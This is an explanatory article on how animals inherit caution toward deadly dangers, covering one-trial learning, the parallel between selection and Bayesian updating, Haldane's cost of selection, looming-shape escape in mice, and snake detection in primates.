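# Innate fears, prepared learning and one-trial aversion as evolved danger priors

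## Dangers that an animal cannot learn about by trial

Animals learn a great deal from their mistakes, but some mistakes kill or cripple them. Many species avoid such dangers at the first encounter or after one bad experience. Biologists and psychologists have studied this early caution since the nineteenth century, and most explain it by natural selection, because animals that lacked it left fewer offspring. A *danger prior* is an inherited expectation or bias that makes an animal treat a cue as dangerous with little or no experience of harm. A *cue* is something the animal can sense, such as a taste, a shape or a visible drop, that may signal danger.

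A young rat on its first trips out of the nest may come across a poisonous food and a high ledge. In principle, it could learn about both by trial, the way it learns where to find water. A nibble of the poison might make it ill for a day, after which it would avoid that food. But a full meal would kill it, and so would a step off the ledge.

Death is the plainest case of a *trap*: a state from which a learner cannot recover whatever it does next. A crippling injury can be a trap too, since a rat with a broken back may live for a while but can no longer feed itself. Losing a meal or a fight is usually not a trap, because the animal can do better tomorrow. (Theorists of artificial learning use the word in much the same sense, and have proved results about what traps do to a learner that starts with no knowledge.)

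Trial and error fails against deadly dangers partly because an animal killed by a mistake cannot learn from it. It also fails because survivors' experience is a biased sample. Suppose a rat tries twenty unfamiliar things, each with a 5 per cent chance of killing it. Only about 36 rats in 100 would survive all twenty. A survivor that judged only by its own experience would conclude that trying unfamiliar things is safe, because none of its twenty trials killed it.

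Some dangers leave an animal no time to learn. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, list the sudden disasters that early mammals faced, among them hunting predators, attacks by their own kind, falling objects, floods and lack of oxygen. Short-lived animals also have little time to benefit from anything they learn. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, describe fruit flies that, without any experience, prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a compound in citrus. This gives their young some protection from parasitic wasps. The same review also warns that unlearned knowledge does not prove that learning would have been deadly. Newly hatched chicks, with no practice, search for a vanished object behind a screen wide enough to hide it, even though a wrong guess does them very little harm.

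### What a prior does

A *prior* is the probability that a learner gives to something before considering the latest evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, combines the prior with the evidence, so the updated probability depends on both.

Suppose that 60 per cent of poisonous foods and 30 per cent of safe ones have a faint bitter smell. The smell is weak evidence of poison. Suppose also that eating poison harms a rat nine times as much as a safe meal benefits it. The rat is then better off leaving the food alone whenever the chance of poison is above one in ten.

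One rat has a high prior and expects 80 of every 1,000 unfamiliar foods to be poisonous. The smell is present in 48 of those 80 foods and in 276 of the 920 safe ones. A food with the smell is therefore poisonous in 48 cases out of 324, or about 15 per cent, and the rat leaves it. A second rat expects only 10 poisonous foods in 1,000. It would find the smell in 6 poisonous foods and 297 safe ones, so the chance of poison is about 2 per cent, and it eats. Both rats have the same evidence and the same stakes, but the second would need four independent hints of this strength before it held back.

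The trusting rat would also have avoided the food if poison did 99 times as much harm as a meal did good, because even a 2 per cent risk would then be too high. So avoidance alone does not show whether an animal expects danger or gives great weight to a danger it thinks unlikely. The phrase "expectation or bias" in the definition of a danger prior covers both.

A rat doesn't have to calculate probabilities to behave this way. Bayes' rule describes what a well-adjusted learner would do, and simple reflexes can approximate it. Some theorists, however, think brains do carry out something close to Bayesian inference. *How to grow a self*, a paper in that tradition, counts evolved expectations among the brain's models of the world and cites newborns' responses to faces and to the way living things move.

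### Conditioning and extinction

Some disasters come with warning signs. A predator may make a faint sound or leave a smell before it strikes, and an animal that connects either cue with the attack can take cover earlier next time. *Conditioning* is learning that one event predicts another, such as a tone predicting a shock. Öhman and Mineka stress that once a cue has become a warning, the animal's defences start before the harm arrives.

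Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, describe a model of how repeated experience builds a memory. In one example, each sighting of a thing adds one unit to its weight in memory, the weight decays by a tenth of a unit per minute, and the memory becomes permanent at four units. An animal that sees the thing every five minutes will form a permanent memory of it within 30 to 40 minutes, but an animal that sees it once an hour never will. Links between two events follow the same rule. The decay usefully clears coincidences from memory, but it would also clear a rare and deadly event. Lotem and Halpern therefore let evolution adjust the settings, so that experiences of danger can carry extra weight. If an attack added four units instead of one, the animal would form a permanent memory after a single attack.

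*Extinction* is the fading of a learned response when harm no longer follows the cue. *Effects of Early Life Stress on the Developing Basolateral Amygdala-Prefrontal Cortex Circuit*, a review of work on rodents, treats extinction in adult animals as a separate process of learning rather than simply erasing the original learning, and notes that a fear that has faded in one place can return when the rat moves to another. In rats younger than about three weeks, the fear does not come back, which suggests that extinction erases it at that age.

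Age also affects what an animal learns from pain. A rat pup that receives a shock along with an odour during its first eight days later approaches the odour, while pups trained the same way after day nine avoid it, according to *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*. One conjecture is that pain in the nest often comes from the mother stepping on her young, and a pup must not learn to avoid her smell. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* adds that the switch comes at about the age when pups start to walk and leave the nest. It also describes a direct test of the mechanism, in which older pups did not learn to avoid the odour when researchers used a drug during training to silence the amygdala, a brain structure central to fear. A strong shock or illness can teach avoidance even in the first week, as *From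 circuits to behavior* points out. Still, the change in how pups learn from pain follows a timetable that they did not learn from being hurt.

### Four forms of inherited caution

Inherited caution can be a fixed response to a cue. For example, *From Resilience to Vulnerability*, a review of stress and development, reports that rat pups begin to freeze at the smell of a strange adult male at about ten days old.

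An evolved danger prior can also bias which associations an animal learns. For example, a rat that falls ill readily associates the illness with a taste it has encountered, but not with a light or a sound.

An animal might also have a very high learning rate for some harms. A rat that steps down from a platform and gets a single shock to its feet will often refuse to step down the next day.

Finally, an animal may be wary of anything unfamiliar, a trait biologists call *neophobia*. A wild rat that finds a new food will often leave it alone at first, or eat only a little.

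These forms protect against different dangers. A learning bias and a high learning rate help only after an animal has survived at least one harmful event or, in some species, watched another animal react to the danger. They cannot protect a rat whose first fall is fatal. The rat needs a response that works before any harm occurs, either a fixed reaction to the sight or feel of a drop or a wariness of strange places.

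Poison leaves more room for learning by trial than other dangers do, because the dose can vary. Neophobia keeps a rat's first helping of a new food small, so a poisonous food makes the rat ill without killing it. Because rats readily link illness with food, one illness is enough to teach the rat to avoid it. The rat therefore does not have to inherit knowledge of which foods are poisonous, only enough caution to survive the first taste.

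Each form also has drawbacks. Neophobia makes rats miss good meals. Lotem and Halpern note that a learner with badly tuned settings may let important information decay, or may store noise and misleading coincidences as if they were facts.

### What "innate" can mean

People often call all such caution innate, but the word has several meanings. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidate definitions and found problems with every one. Three meanings matter most for fear: a trait may be present at birth, it may develop without the relevant experience (roughly what "unlearned" means), or it may exist because natural selection favoured it.

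These meanings do not always go together, though scientists have often treated them as if they did. Rat pups seem to freeze at a strange male's smell without learning to, yet newborn pups do not freeze. Extra corticosterone, a stress hormone, on day eight makes defensive reactions to odours appear earlier, and removing the adrenal glands, which make the hormone, delays them.

Experience before hatching helps mallard ducklings develop a skill that looks like an instinct. Soon after hatching, they recognise the call of an adult of their species, but they do so better if they heard their own calls while still in the egg, even though those calls differ in many ways from the adult's.

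A learned skill can also be a product of selection. Mameli and Bateson give the example of ospreys, which take a long time to learn to snatch fish from the water. If a gene made some ospreys more inclined or better able to learn this, and those birds left more young, selection would have spread a skill that every bird still has to learn. Conversely, a trait that needs no learning may have no history of selection in its favour, because it arose as a by-product of something else. An unlearned fear could arise this way too. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, argues that for human psychology in particular, it is highly unreliable to infer that a trait needs no learning because selection produced it.

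Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of behaviour, tried to defend the word "innate" by asking where an animal's information comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) explains his view with calluses. A person's calluses form where the skin has rubbed, so they reflect that person's own history. Ostriches have calluses at the right pressure points before any rubbing, and Lorenz held that advance information of this kind must come from selection. His critics answered that experience affects development in too many ways to divide information cleanly into inherited and acquired. The dispute continues, and Dhein defends the contrast between instinct and learning against philosophers and biologists who would abandon it.

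An *unlearned fear* is a defensive response that appears the first time an animal meets a cue, without relevant experience. The further claim that selection produced the response needs its own evidence.

### Rearing animals without an experience

Experimenters can test whether a response is unlearned by raising an animal without a particular experience, then presenting the cue for the first time and watching what the animal does. Ethologists call this the deprivation experiment. If a songbird that has never heard its own species sing produces the normal song the following spring, it did not copy the song from other birds. An animal that has never met a particular danger is called a *naive animal*, and the test depends on its first reaction to that danger.

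The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that a positive result shows only that the missing experience was unnecessary, and that any other experience could still have contributed. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology alongside Lorenz, came to agree, and wrote that the conclusion "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms". For example, an experimenter who kept the mallard ducklings away from adult ducks would not have kept them from hearing themselves.

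Animals can also learn during the test itself. Lorenz worried about this in the case of male sticklebacks, small fish that were said to attack red-bellied rivals even after growing up alone. He reasoned that a fish might inherit only a response to red, then learn very quickly that the red belongs underneath if the first model it sees is colored that way. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, imagines a chick that learns before hatching. Red spots on the inside of its eggshell train it to peck at small red things, and after hatching it pecks at red seeds on sight. A test on the hatchling would wrongly label the pecking innate. No such chick is known, but the example shows that a test which begins at hatching may miss earlier learning. Mameli and Bateson also note that the famous experiment behind the stickleback case has not been replicated.

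Negative results can mislead just as easily. An animal that shows no fear may have lacked something it needed to develop normally, or the test may have left out whatever triggers the response. For example, a researcher might raise rodents in the dark to rule out visual learning, but Versace and Vallortigara point out that this prevents the visual cortex from maturing fully. A dark-reared rat may therefore walk over an edge because it sees the edge poorly, not because it lacks a fear of heights.

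Much of the best evidence comes from chicks and insects. Chicks can walk, see and feed soon after hatching, so experimenters can control nearly everything that happens to them before a test. Human babies have months of experience before they can crawl to an edge, and raising them in isolation would be unethical. Even with a chick or a rat, an experiment rules out only the kinds of experience it removes. If a rat that has never fallen stops at a ledge, it did not learn its caution from falls, but it may still have learned something from stumbling about the nest. Ruling that out would take another experiment that removed that experience as well.

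## How natural selection turns deaths into inherited expectations

When a rat dies in a fall, its death changes the makeup of the population. If wary rats die less often than bold ones, and wariness runs in families, the next generation will contain a slightly larger share of wary rats. Over many generations, this can produce rats that stop at a ledge without ever having fallen.

### How an avoiding variant spreads

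The arithmetic is simplest in a haploid population, in which each animal carries one copy of every gene. (Rats and people are diploid, with two copies.) Suppose that a danger kills 2 per cent of the animals in each generation before they breed, and that one animal in 1,000 carries a genetic variant that makes it avoid the danger completely. Avoidance leaves less time for feeding and lowers *fitness*, the average number of offspring that an animal leaves, by 0.5 per cent. If an animal with neither disadvantage has a fitness of 1, the avoiders have 0.995 and the others 0.98.

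A million such animals would include 1,000 avoiders and 999,000 others. After one generation, the same calculation gives 995 avoiders and 979,020 others. Both groups have shrunk, but the avoiders' share has risen from 0.1000 to 0.1015 per cent. The odds of avoiders to others grow by a factor of 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153, every generation. For the avoiders to make up half the population, the odds must rise from 1:999 to 1:1, which takes ln(999)/ln(1.0153) generations, or about 455.

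The variant spreads slowly at first, taking about 152 generations to reach 1 per cent of the population and 310 to reach 10 per cent. It spreads much faster when the danger is deadlier. If the danger killed 20 per cent of non-avoiders, avoiders would reach half the population in about 32 generations. At 0.6 per cent, barely more than the fitness lost through avoidance, they would need nearly 6,900.

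### The same equation as Bayes' rule

Let *x* be a variant's share, *w* its fitness and *w̄* the average fitness of the population. The variant's share in the next generation is then

*x′ = x · w / w̄*

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E*:

*P(H|E) = P(H) · P(E|H) / P(E)*

The two have the same form. Harper (2009) matched them term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009) independently found the same correspondence in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. In the first generation of the example, the terms match as follows.

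| In the population | Value | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiders' share before selection | 0.001 | Prior probability of the hypothesis |
| Avoiders' fitness | 0.995 | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true |
| Average fitness | 0.980 | Probability of the evidence overall |
| Avoiders' share after selection | 0.001015 | Updated probability |

Each generation therefore acts like one piece of very weak evidence. The bitter smell in the earlier example was twice as common in poisonous foods as in safe ones, so a single sniff doubled the odds, for the rat, that the food was poisonous. Selection takes about 46 generations to double the odds of the avoiding variant.

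Avoidance can spread even if the danger does not strike in every generation. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection, without new variation, in a fluctuating environment, where the outcome depends on the long-run average of the logarithm of relative fitness. If the danger kills 20 per cent of the non-avoiders in every tenth generation and is absent in the other nine, the avoiders' share of the population shrinks in the safe generations, because caution then lowers their fitness without any benefit. They still reach half the population in about 400 generations.

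Here the updating happens in the population, not in each animal. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) contrasts its own model, in which the replicator equation performs the update, with models in which the players reason by Bayes' rule and selection acts on their strategies. An animal that carries one variant for life is more like a single hypothesis than a learner weighing several. If half the population avoids a danger, that doesn't mean each animal is 50 per cent sure the danger is real.

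Selection among variants that differ in caution can give an individual its own prior. The two rats in the earlier example could be such variants, with the wary one expecting 80 poisonous foods in every 1,000 and the trusting one expecting 10. If 80 in 1,000 local foods are poisonous, the trusting rat loses, on average, about half a meal's worth of benefit each time it eats a bitter-smelling food. If only 10 are, the wary rat gives up about four-fifths of a meal each time it refuses one. The variant whose expectation suits the local foods leaves more young, which inherit its expectation.

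### The cost in deaths

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths such a change requires in *The cost of natural selection* (1957). He counted *selective deaths*, meaning those that would not have happened if every animal had been of the best type. The count also includes young that were never born because their parents were less fertile.

Call the variant's net advantage *s* (about 0.015 here) and its share of the population *p*. In each generation, selective deaths remove about *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, since only non-avoiders suffer the disadvantage, and the variant's share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*). According to *Natural selection and gene substitution*, this growth formula works reasonably well for growing and shrinking populations as well as steady ones. Dividing the deaths by the growth gives 1/*p* deaths per head for each unit of increase in the share. Adding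 this up from a starting share of 1 in 1,000 until every animal carries the variant gives ln(1,000), or about 6.9 deaths per head.

Selective deaths total about 6.9 times the population's size before the avoidance variant is fixed, meaning that every animal carries it. A population that stays at 10,000 would lose about 69,000 animals this way. About nine-tenths of these deaths come before the avoiders reach half the population, because each gain in the variant's frequency takes more deaths while the variant is rare.

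The advantage *s* cancels out of the sum. A deadlier danger kills more animals per generation but for fewer generations, so the total stays roughly the same unless selection is very strong. The variant's starting share matters more. For a variant that began at 1 in a million, deaths would total about 13.8 times the population size.

The figure of 6.9 also has a Bayesian meaning. Shalizi points out that Haldane defined the "intensity of selection" as the logarithm of the ratio of the best type's later share to its original share. In Bayes' rule, the same quantity measures how much the evidence has raised the probability of a hypothesis. For a rise from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, it is ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

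Haldane thought these deaths limited the speed of evolution. He estimated that replacing one gene variant with another typically takes a number of deaths equal to about 30 times the population size. He also assumed that differences between genotypes explain only about a tenth of all deaths, which would allow roughly one replacement every 300 generations. But he had no evidence for the one-tenth figure, and later theory loosened the limit considerably.

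### Chance in small populations

The example so far assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In a real population, some wary rats drown and some bold ones never meet a predator. The resulting random change in a variant's share of the population is called *genetic drift*. Its strength depends on the *effective population size* (*Ne*), which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. *Ne* is usually smaller than the number of animals alive.

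In a diploid population, selection is weak relative to genetic drift when a variant's net advantage is below roughly 1/(2*Ne*), where *Ne* is the effective population size. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) assume an effective size of 10,000 for a calculation about the human genome. At that size, the threshold is 1 in 20,000, and the avoiding variant's advantage of 1.5 per cent is about 300 times that. If a different danger killed only one animal in 50,000 per generation, selection could not reliably spread a variant that avoided it, even if avoidance had no drawbacks.

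Even a variant above the threshold can be lost by chance, because every new variant begins as a single copy. A standard approximation for its chance of eventually taking over is twice its advantage. For the avoiding variant that is about 3 per cent, so about 97 in 100 such mutations would disappear. The example gets around this problem by starting with 1,000 avoiders among a million animals.

Drift also has a counterpart in statistics. A particle filter approximates Bayes' rule with a limited set of guesses, copying those that fit the data and dropping the rest. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) show in *Bayes and Darwin* that it works the same way as the Wright–Fisher model, the textbook model of a finite population. A filter with few guesses can drop a good one by chance, much as a small population can lose a useful fear.

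### How much information selection can store

Hledík and colleagues measure the effect of selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They compare what evolution would produce with selection and without it. Suppose any of the four DNA letters would be equally likely at a given place without selection. If selection always puts the same letter there, that place holds two bits. The place holds less than that if selection only makes one letter somewhat more common.

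The information a population can gain per generation has a proven upper limit, which is the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies among its members. The limit doubles in sexual species if selection acts on both parents. Earlier theorists left out the population size, which made their limit far stricter.

A population approaches the new limit only when selection on each gene is weak. When selection is as strong as possible, only carriers of a favoured variant breed, and the variant takes over in a single generation. This yields one bit per unit of cost, whereas weak selection can yield as many bits per unit as there are individuals in the population.

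Mutation keeps eroding the information that selection has built up, so selection is needed to keep that information as well as to gain it. One simulation followed 40 haploid individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version. Selection on any single gene was too weak to overcome drift. It maintained only about 0.088 bits per gene, so the helpful version turned up about 67 per cent of the time instead of 50. Across all 1,000 genes, this added up to 88 bits and a large change in the trait they controlled. The simulation shuffled the parents' genes freely in each generation, and a population can maintain much less information without such shuffling.

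Selection can strengthen a fear influenced by many genes even when each gene's own effect is below the drift threshold. It still can't strengthen the fear of a danger that kills one animal in 50,000, because the advantage of the whole trait is too small, and dividing it among many genes makes each gene's share even smaller.

The limit is high enough that, with an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. But their result weakens the argument that Haldane's cost restricts evolution to a handful of inherited fears.

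### From learned to inborn avoidance

Learning to avoid a danger may also affect how inborn avoidance evolves. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Osborn each proposed a version of what biologists now call the *Baldwin effect*. Suppose a new poisonous plant appears, and rats can learn to avoid it after one illness. Learning keeps the population alive, but each rat still gets sick once. A rat born with some dislike of the plant's taste eats less of it and learns sooner, so it leaves slightly more young. Over many generations the dislike can grow until rats avoid the plant without tasting it. What a rat learns does not pass into its genes, and learning only affects which genes natural selection favors.

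Learning could instead slow the evolution of an inborn response. If every rat soon learns to avoid the plant, a rat born with a liking for it does almost as well as one born with a dislike, so selection acts only weakly on the genetic difference. Models have supported both predictions, depending on their assumptions about the drawbacks and limits of learning.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, tested the question on fruit flies. In each generation, flies chose whether to lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. In the "Learning Orange" populations, the pineapple jelly contained quinine during the first period. Quinine tastes bitter to flies and kills their larvae, so the flies could learn to avoid pineapple. Mery and Kawecki then offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next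 generation from eggs laid on orange, mostly in the third period. The "Innate Orange" populations went through the same selection but were never exposed to quinine. Two more sets of populations had the fruits reversed.

The experiment ran for 47 generations. To measure inborn preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies that had received no quinine training. Compared with populations that had not been able to learn, those that had evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange when selected for orange, but a stronger one for pineapple when selected for pineapple. After 46 generations, the four surviving Learning Pineapple populations laid 45 to 52 per cent of their eggs on pineapple without training, against 41 to 43 per cent for the Innate Pineapple populations. The flies had started at about 42 per cent, so selection without learning had hardly changed their preference.

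Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning evens out the differences that selection works on if it mainly helps flies with the weakest inborn preference, but magnifies them if it mainly helps flies already inclined toward the right choice.

The pineapple result is hard to interpret, however. The Learning Pineapple flies showed no detectable response to training against orange, the same training their ancestors had received, in the period that decided which eggs would form the next generation. Perhaps only a few flies learned, or the response was stronger in earlier generations. An insecticide accident also wiped out 14 of the 39 populations at generation 27. The experiment shows that an opportunity to learn can change how an inborn preference evolves, but it is weak evidence that learning usually speeds up that evolution.

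The experiment showed more clearly that the ability to learn improved. By generation 46, both sets of Learning populations responded to training, while the Innate populations did not. The same fruit was the right choice in every generation, although biologists had often argued that learning is useful only when conditions change. A constant danger may therefore produce better learners as well as fixed fears, but only if the animals survive the experience they learn from, so the Baldwin effect cannot help rats with high ledges unless they first learn something from smaller falls or from seeing other rats.

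### Where the comparison with Bayes' rule breaks down

Sharing an equation with Bayesian updating does not prove that selection is a form of inference. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the replicator equation describes proportional growth in general. Money in savings accounts with different interest rates follows it too. The account with the highest rate makes up a growing share of the total, but nobody would call this learning. Shalizi claimed only that Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation. Harper likewise treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the equation, because a variant's fitness can depend on how common the other variants are. For instance, if most rats avoid open ground, owls may hunt elsewhere, and the few bold rats will then do well.

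Selection also favours variants whose carriers leave more young, whereas Bayes' rule favours hypotheses that make the evidence more probable. The number of young depends on the drawbacks of avoiding a danger as well as on the danger itself. If the danger in the first example killed 0.4 per cent of non-avoiders instead of 2 per cent, it would still be real, but avoiders would lose more young through avoidance than they gained from it, and they would die out. Nor would selection favour avoiding a danger that killed only animals too old to breed or to help their young.

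Selection is also limited to variants that already exist. A variant with a share of zero stays at zero however many animals die, just as no evidence can raise a hypothesis from a prior of zero. Shalizi studied Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are all false and found that, under certain conditions, their probabilities concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. In one example, the data are a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length, so a single 1 between two 0s never occurs. Every hypothesis open to the learner allows that pattern. The learner's predictions still become as good as if it knew the rule, yet it never concludes that the pattern is impossible. By analogy, selection can produce rats that behave well around most ledges even if no available variant responds to exactly the features that make a ledge deadly.

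Mutation, which supplies new variants, has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, and theorists disagree about how much this matters. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches mutation to the prediction step in methods that track a changing world, where the learner shifts some probability between hypotheses before the next evidence arrives. Iacovacci thinks the analogy with learning fails here and compares mutation to an experiment instead. A mutant offspring is like a treated patient, its unmutated parent is the control, and the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's effect. His account covers asexual organisms in unchanging environments, so it does not yet apply directly to rats. But it describes where a new fear comes from, while the replicator equation describes only how the fear spreads once some animals have it.

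A rat inherits a way of developing and behaving, not a statement that ledges are deadly or a record of how many rats fell. Selection acts on what the rat does at the edge, whether it stops because it expects to fall or because it dislikes the sight of a drop.

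## Fears that appear without experience: looming shapes, predator odours and snakes

A mouse's fear of a dark shape growing overhead is one of the clearest unlearned fears in any mammal. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice, one at a time, in a box with a monitor for a ceiling and a small nest in one corner. After ten minutes under a plain grey screen, a black disc appeared above the mouse. In a quarter of a second it grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle, about the width of a thumb and then of a spread hand, both at arm's length. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and three started running before it reached full size. The rest froze, often until the display ended.

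Similar displays had much weaker effects. Mice did not flee within a second from a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, or a disc that darkened without growing. The black disc caused no escapes when it appeared on a screen below the floor or when it grew ten times more slowly. When it grew ten times faster, the mice fled later. The response seems to need a dark edge that spreads outward, overhead and at roughly the right speed, because mice that simply disliked sudden changes would have fled from the other displays too.

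The mice were 8 to 12 weeks old and came from a laboratory supplier, so they had almost certainly never met a hawk. They had probably seen hands reach down to pick them up, and the experiment did not rule out that this influenced their response. Mice in a colony at Harvard always fled, whereas some at Caltech froze, and Yilmaz and Meister suspect that housing explains the difference. *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses* (2025) notes that rearing young mice in the dark disrupts their defences, although this may be because they see the disc poorly.

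### The circuit behind the response

The response begins in the retina. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies one type of retinal cell that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. Mammalian eyes have separate channels for things getting lighter and things getting darker. *Molecular mechanism establishing the OFF pathway in vision* (2025) reports that the looming signal travels mainly through the darkening channel, which would explain why white discs trigger the response so poorly.

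The signal goes from the eye to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. As summarised in *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes*, a 2025 paper on mice with a mutation linked to developmental disorders, neurons in the colliculus then excite a second midbrain region, the dorsal periaqueductal grey, whose neurons start an escape once their input passes a threshold. The more salient the disc, the stronger this excitation. The cortex can adjust the process through its connections to the colliculus, but a mouse that runs within 250 milliseconds has little time for elaborate processing.

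The threshold differs between species. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared the deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense vegetation, with its close relative the oldfield mouse, *P. polionotus*, which lives in open fields. All the mice came from wild stock but were born in the laboratory. Most mice of both species froze when the disc was faint and fled when it was fully black. At an intermediate contrast of 72 per cent, 24 of 25 deer mice fled but only 6 of 28 oldfield mice did. A harsh rising sound produced a similar difference.

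Neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, so both apparently see the disc equally well. The difference appeared in the periaqueductal grey. When Baier and colleagues activated neurons there with light, deer mice sped up but oldfield mice did not. Suppressing the same neurons in deer mice made them flee as late as oldfield mice.

A third species, which shares much of the deer mouse's range, also flees, so the tendency to freeze probably evolved in the oldfield mouse's lineage. Freezing makes sense in an open field, where a running mouse is easy to spot, but two species are too few to prove that habitat caused the difference. Hopi Hoekstra, one of the senior researchers, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new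 ones. Here, selection seems to have changed how much evidence of an attack a mouse needs before it runs.

Circumstances also change the response within a single species. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled in 75 per cent of trials with a disc overhead but in only 53 per cent with one at the side, and they took longer to start fleeing from the side disc. *Rank- and threat-dependent social modulation of innate defensive behaviors* (2026) found that a companion's presence weakens the response, and that how much depends on the animals' social rank. The inherited response can also weaken after harmless encounters, a process called extinction. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) found that this relies on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

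### Predator odours

Rodents also avoid the smells of predators they have never met. In 2011 David Ferrero, Stephen Liberles and colleagues isolated one such cue, the compound 2-phenylethylamine, from bobcat urine. They tested urine from 38 mammal species and found that some carnivores produced over 3,000 times as much of the compound as plant-eaters. Laboratory rats and mice kept away from it. Carnivore urine repelled them less after the researchers removed the compound with an enzyme. Because many carnivores produce the compound, one inherited response can protect a rat from several predators, including some its ancestors never met.

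An animal can smell a predator without fearing it. In 2007 Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues engineered mice that lacked the smell-detecting cells in one zone of the nose. These mice did not avoid a compound from fox droppings that normal mice avoid without training. They could still smell it and learned to avoid it through conditioning. Unlearned and learned avoidance of the same smell therefore depend on partly separate inputs to the brain.

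Laboratory mice seem to freeze more under a looming disc than at a predator's smell, according to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*. Yilmaz and Meister suggest that freezing helps a mouse avoid movements and sounds that a hawk could detect. If a mouse can smell a predator, the predator is already close, so leaving may be safer. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has tested it by comparing how many mice survive with each response.

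### Are monkeys born afraid of snakes?

The claim that monkeys and people have an inborn fear of snakes can mean three things: that they are afraid the first time they see a snake, that they notice snakes sooner than other things without being afraid of them, or that they learn to fear snakes unusually easily. An animal could have any one of these traits without the other two, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

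In 1980, Susan Mineka, Richard Keir and Veda Price tested for fear itself by comparing 10 rhesus monkeys raised in the wild with 10 raised in a laboratory. Each monkey could reach for food on the far side of a real snake, a toy snake, a model snake or some other snake-like object. The researchers recorded whether it was willing to reach and how disturbed it became. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of the real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only very mildly. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reproduces the study's abstract.

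If rhesus monkeys had a strong unlearned fear of snakes, most of the laboratory animals should have shown it. The simplest explanation is that most rhesus monkeys need some relevant experience before they become strongly afraid. For the wild monkeys, that experience may not have involved snakes, because the two groups' lives differed in many other ways. A laboratory upbringing might also have stopped an inborn fear from developing normally.

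Other studies, however, suggest that fear of snakes can appear without experience. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* cites work in which captive-born macaques, as well as some birds and geckos, recognised snakes as dangerous. In one experiment, infant capuchin monkeys with an intact superior colliculus avoided food near a model snake, while those with a damaged one kept reaching for the food. But a model snake is also an unfamiliar object, so neophobia could account for some of this caution. To show a fear of snakes specifically, an experiment needs to compare the model with an equally unfamiliar object that is not a snake.

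### The snake detection theory

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell has proposed, in her *snake detection theory*, that snakes were the first major predators of primates and that the danger they posed drove the evolution of primates' exceptional vision. *Titi monkey neophobia and visual abilities allow for fast responses* explains why snakes would favour good close-range vision. Most predators are best spotted from far away, but a snake is a threat only when it is near. The theory is about seeing snakes, so it could be true even if no monkey were born afraid of them.

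Isbell predicted that some neurons in the pulvinar would respond especially to snakes. The pulvinar is a visual relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and parts of it exist only in primates. In *Pulvinar neurons reveal neurobiological evidence of past selection for rapid detection*, Van Le, Isbell and colleagues (2013) recorded from 745 pulvinar neurons in two Japanese macaques while the monkeys looked at pictures of snakes, monkey faces, monkey hands and simple shapes. Of these neurons, 105 responded to at least one picture, and the researchers tested 91 of the 105 with the full set.

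| Pictures that drew the strongest response | Neurons | Share of the 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Snakes | 37 | 41% |
| Monkey faces | 26 | 29% |
| Monkey hands | 17 | 19% |
| Simple shapes | 11 | 12% |

The faster neurons responded to snakes after about 55 milliseconds on average, sooner than to any other kind of picture. Blurring the snake pictures did not weaken the response, but cutting them into 64 pieces and shuffling the pieces did. Coarse visual information is therefore enough to produce the response, as long as the parts of the picture stay in their normal arrangement.

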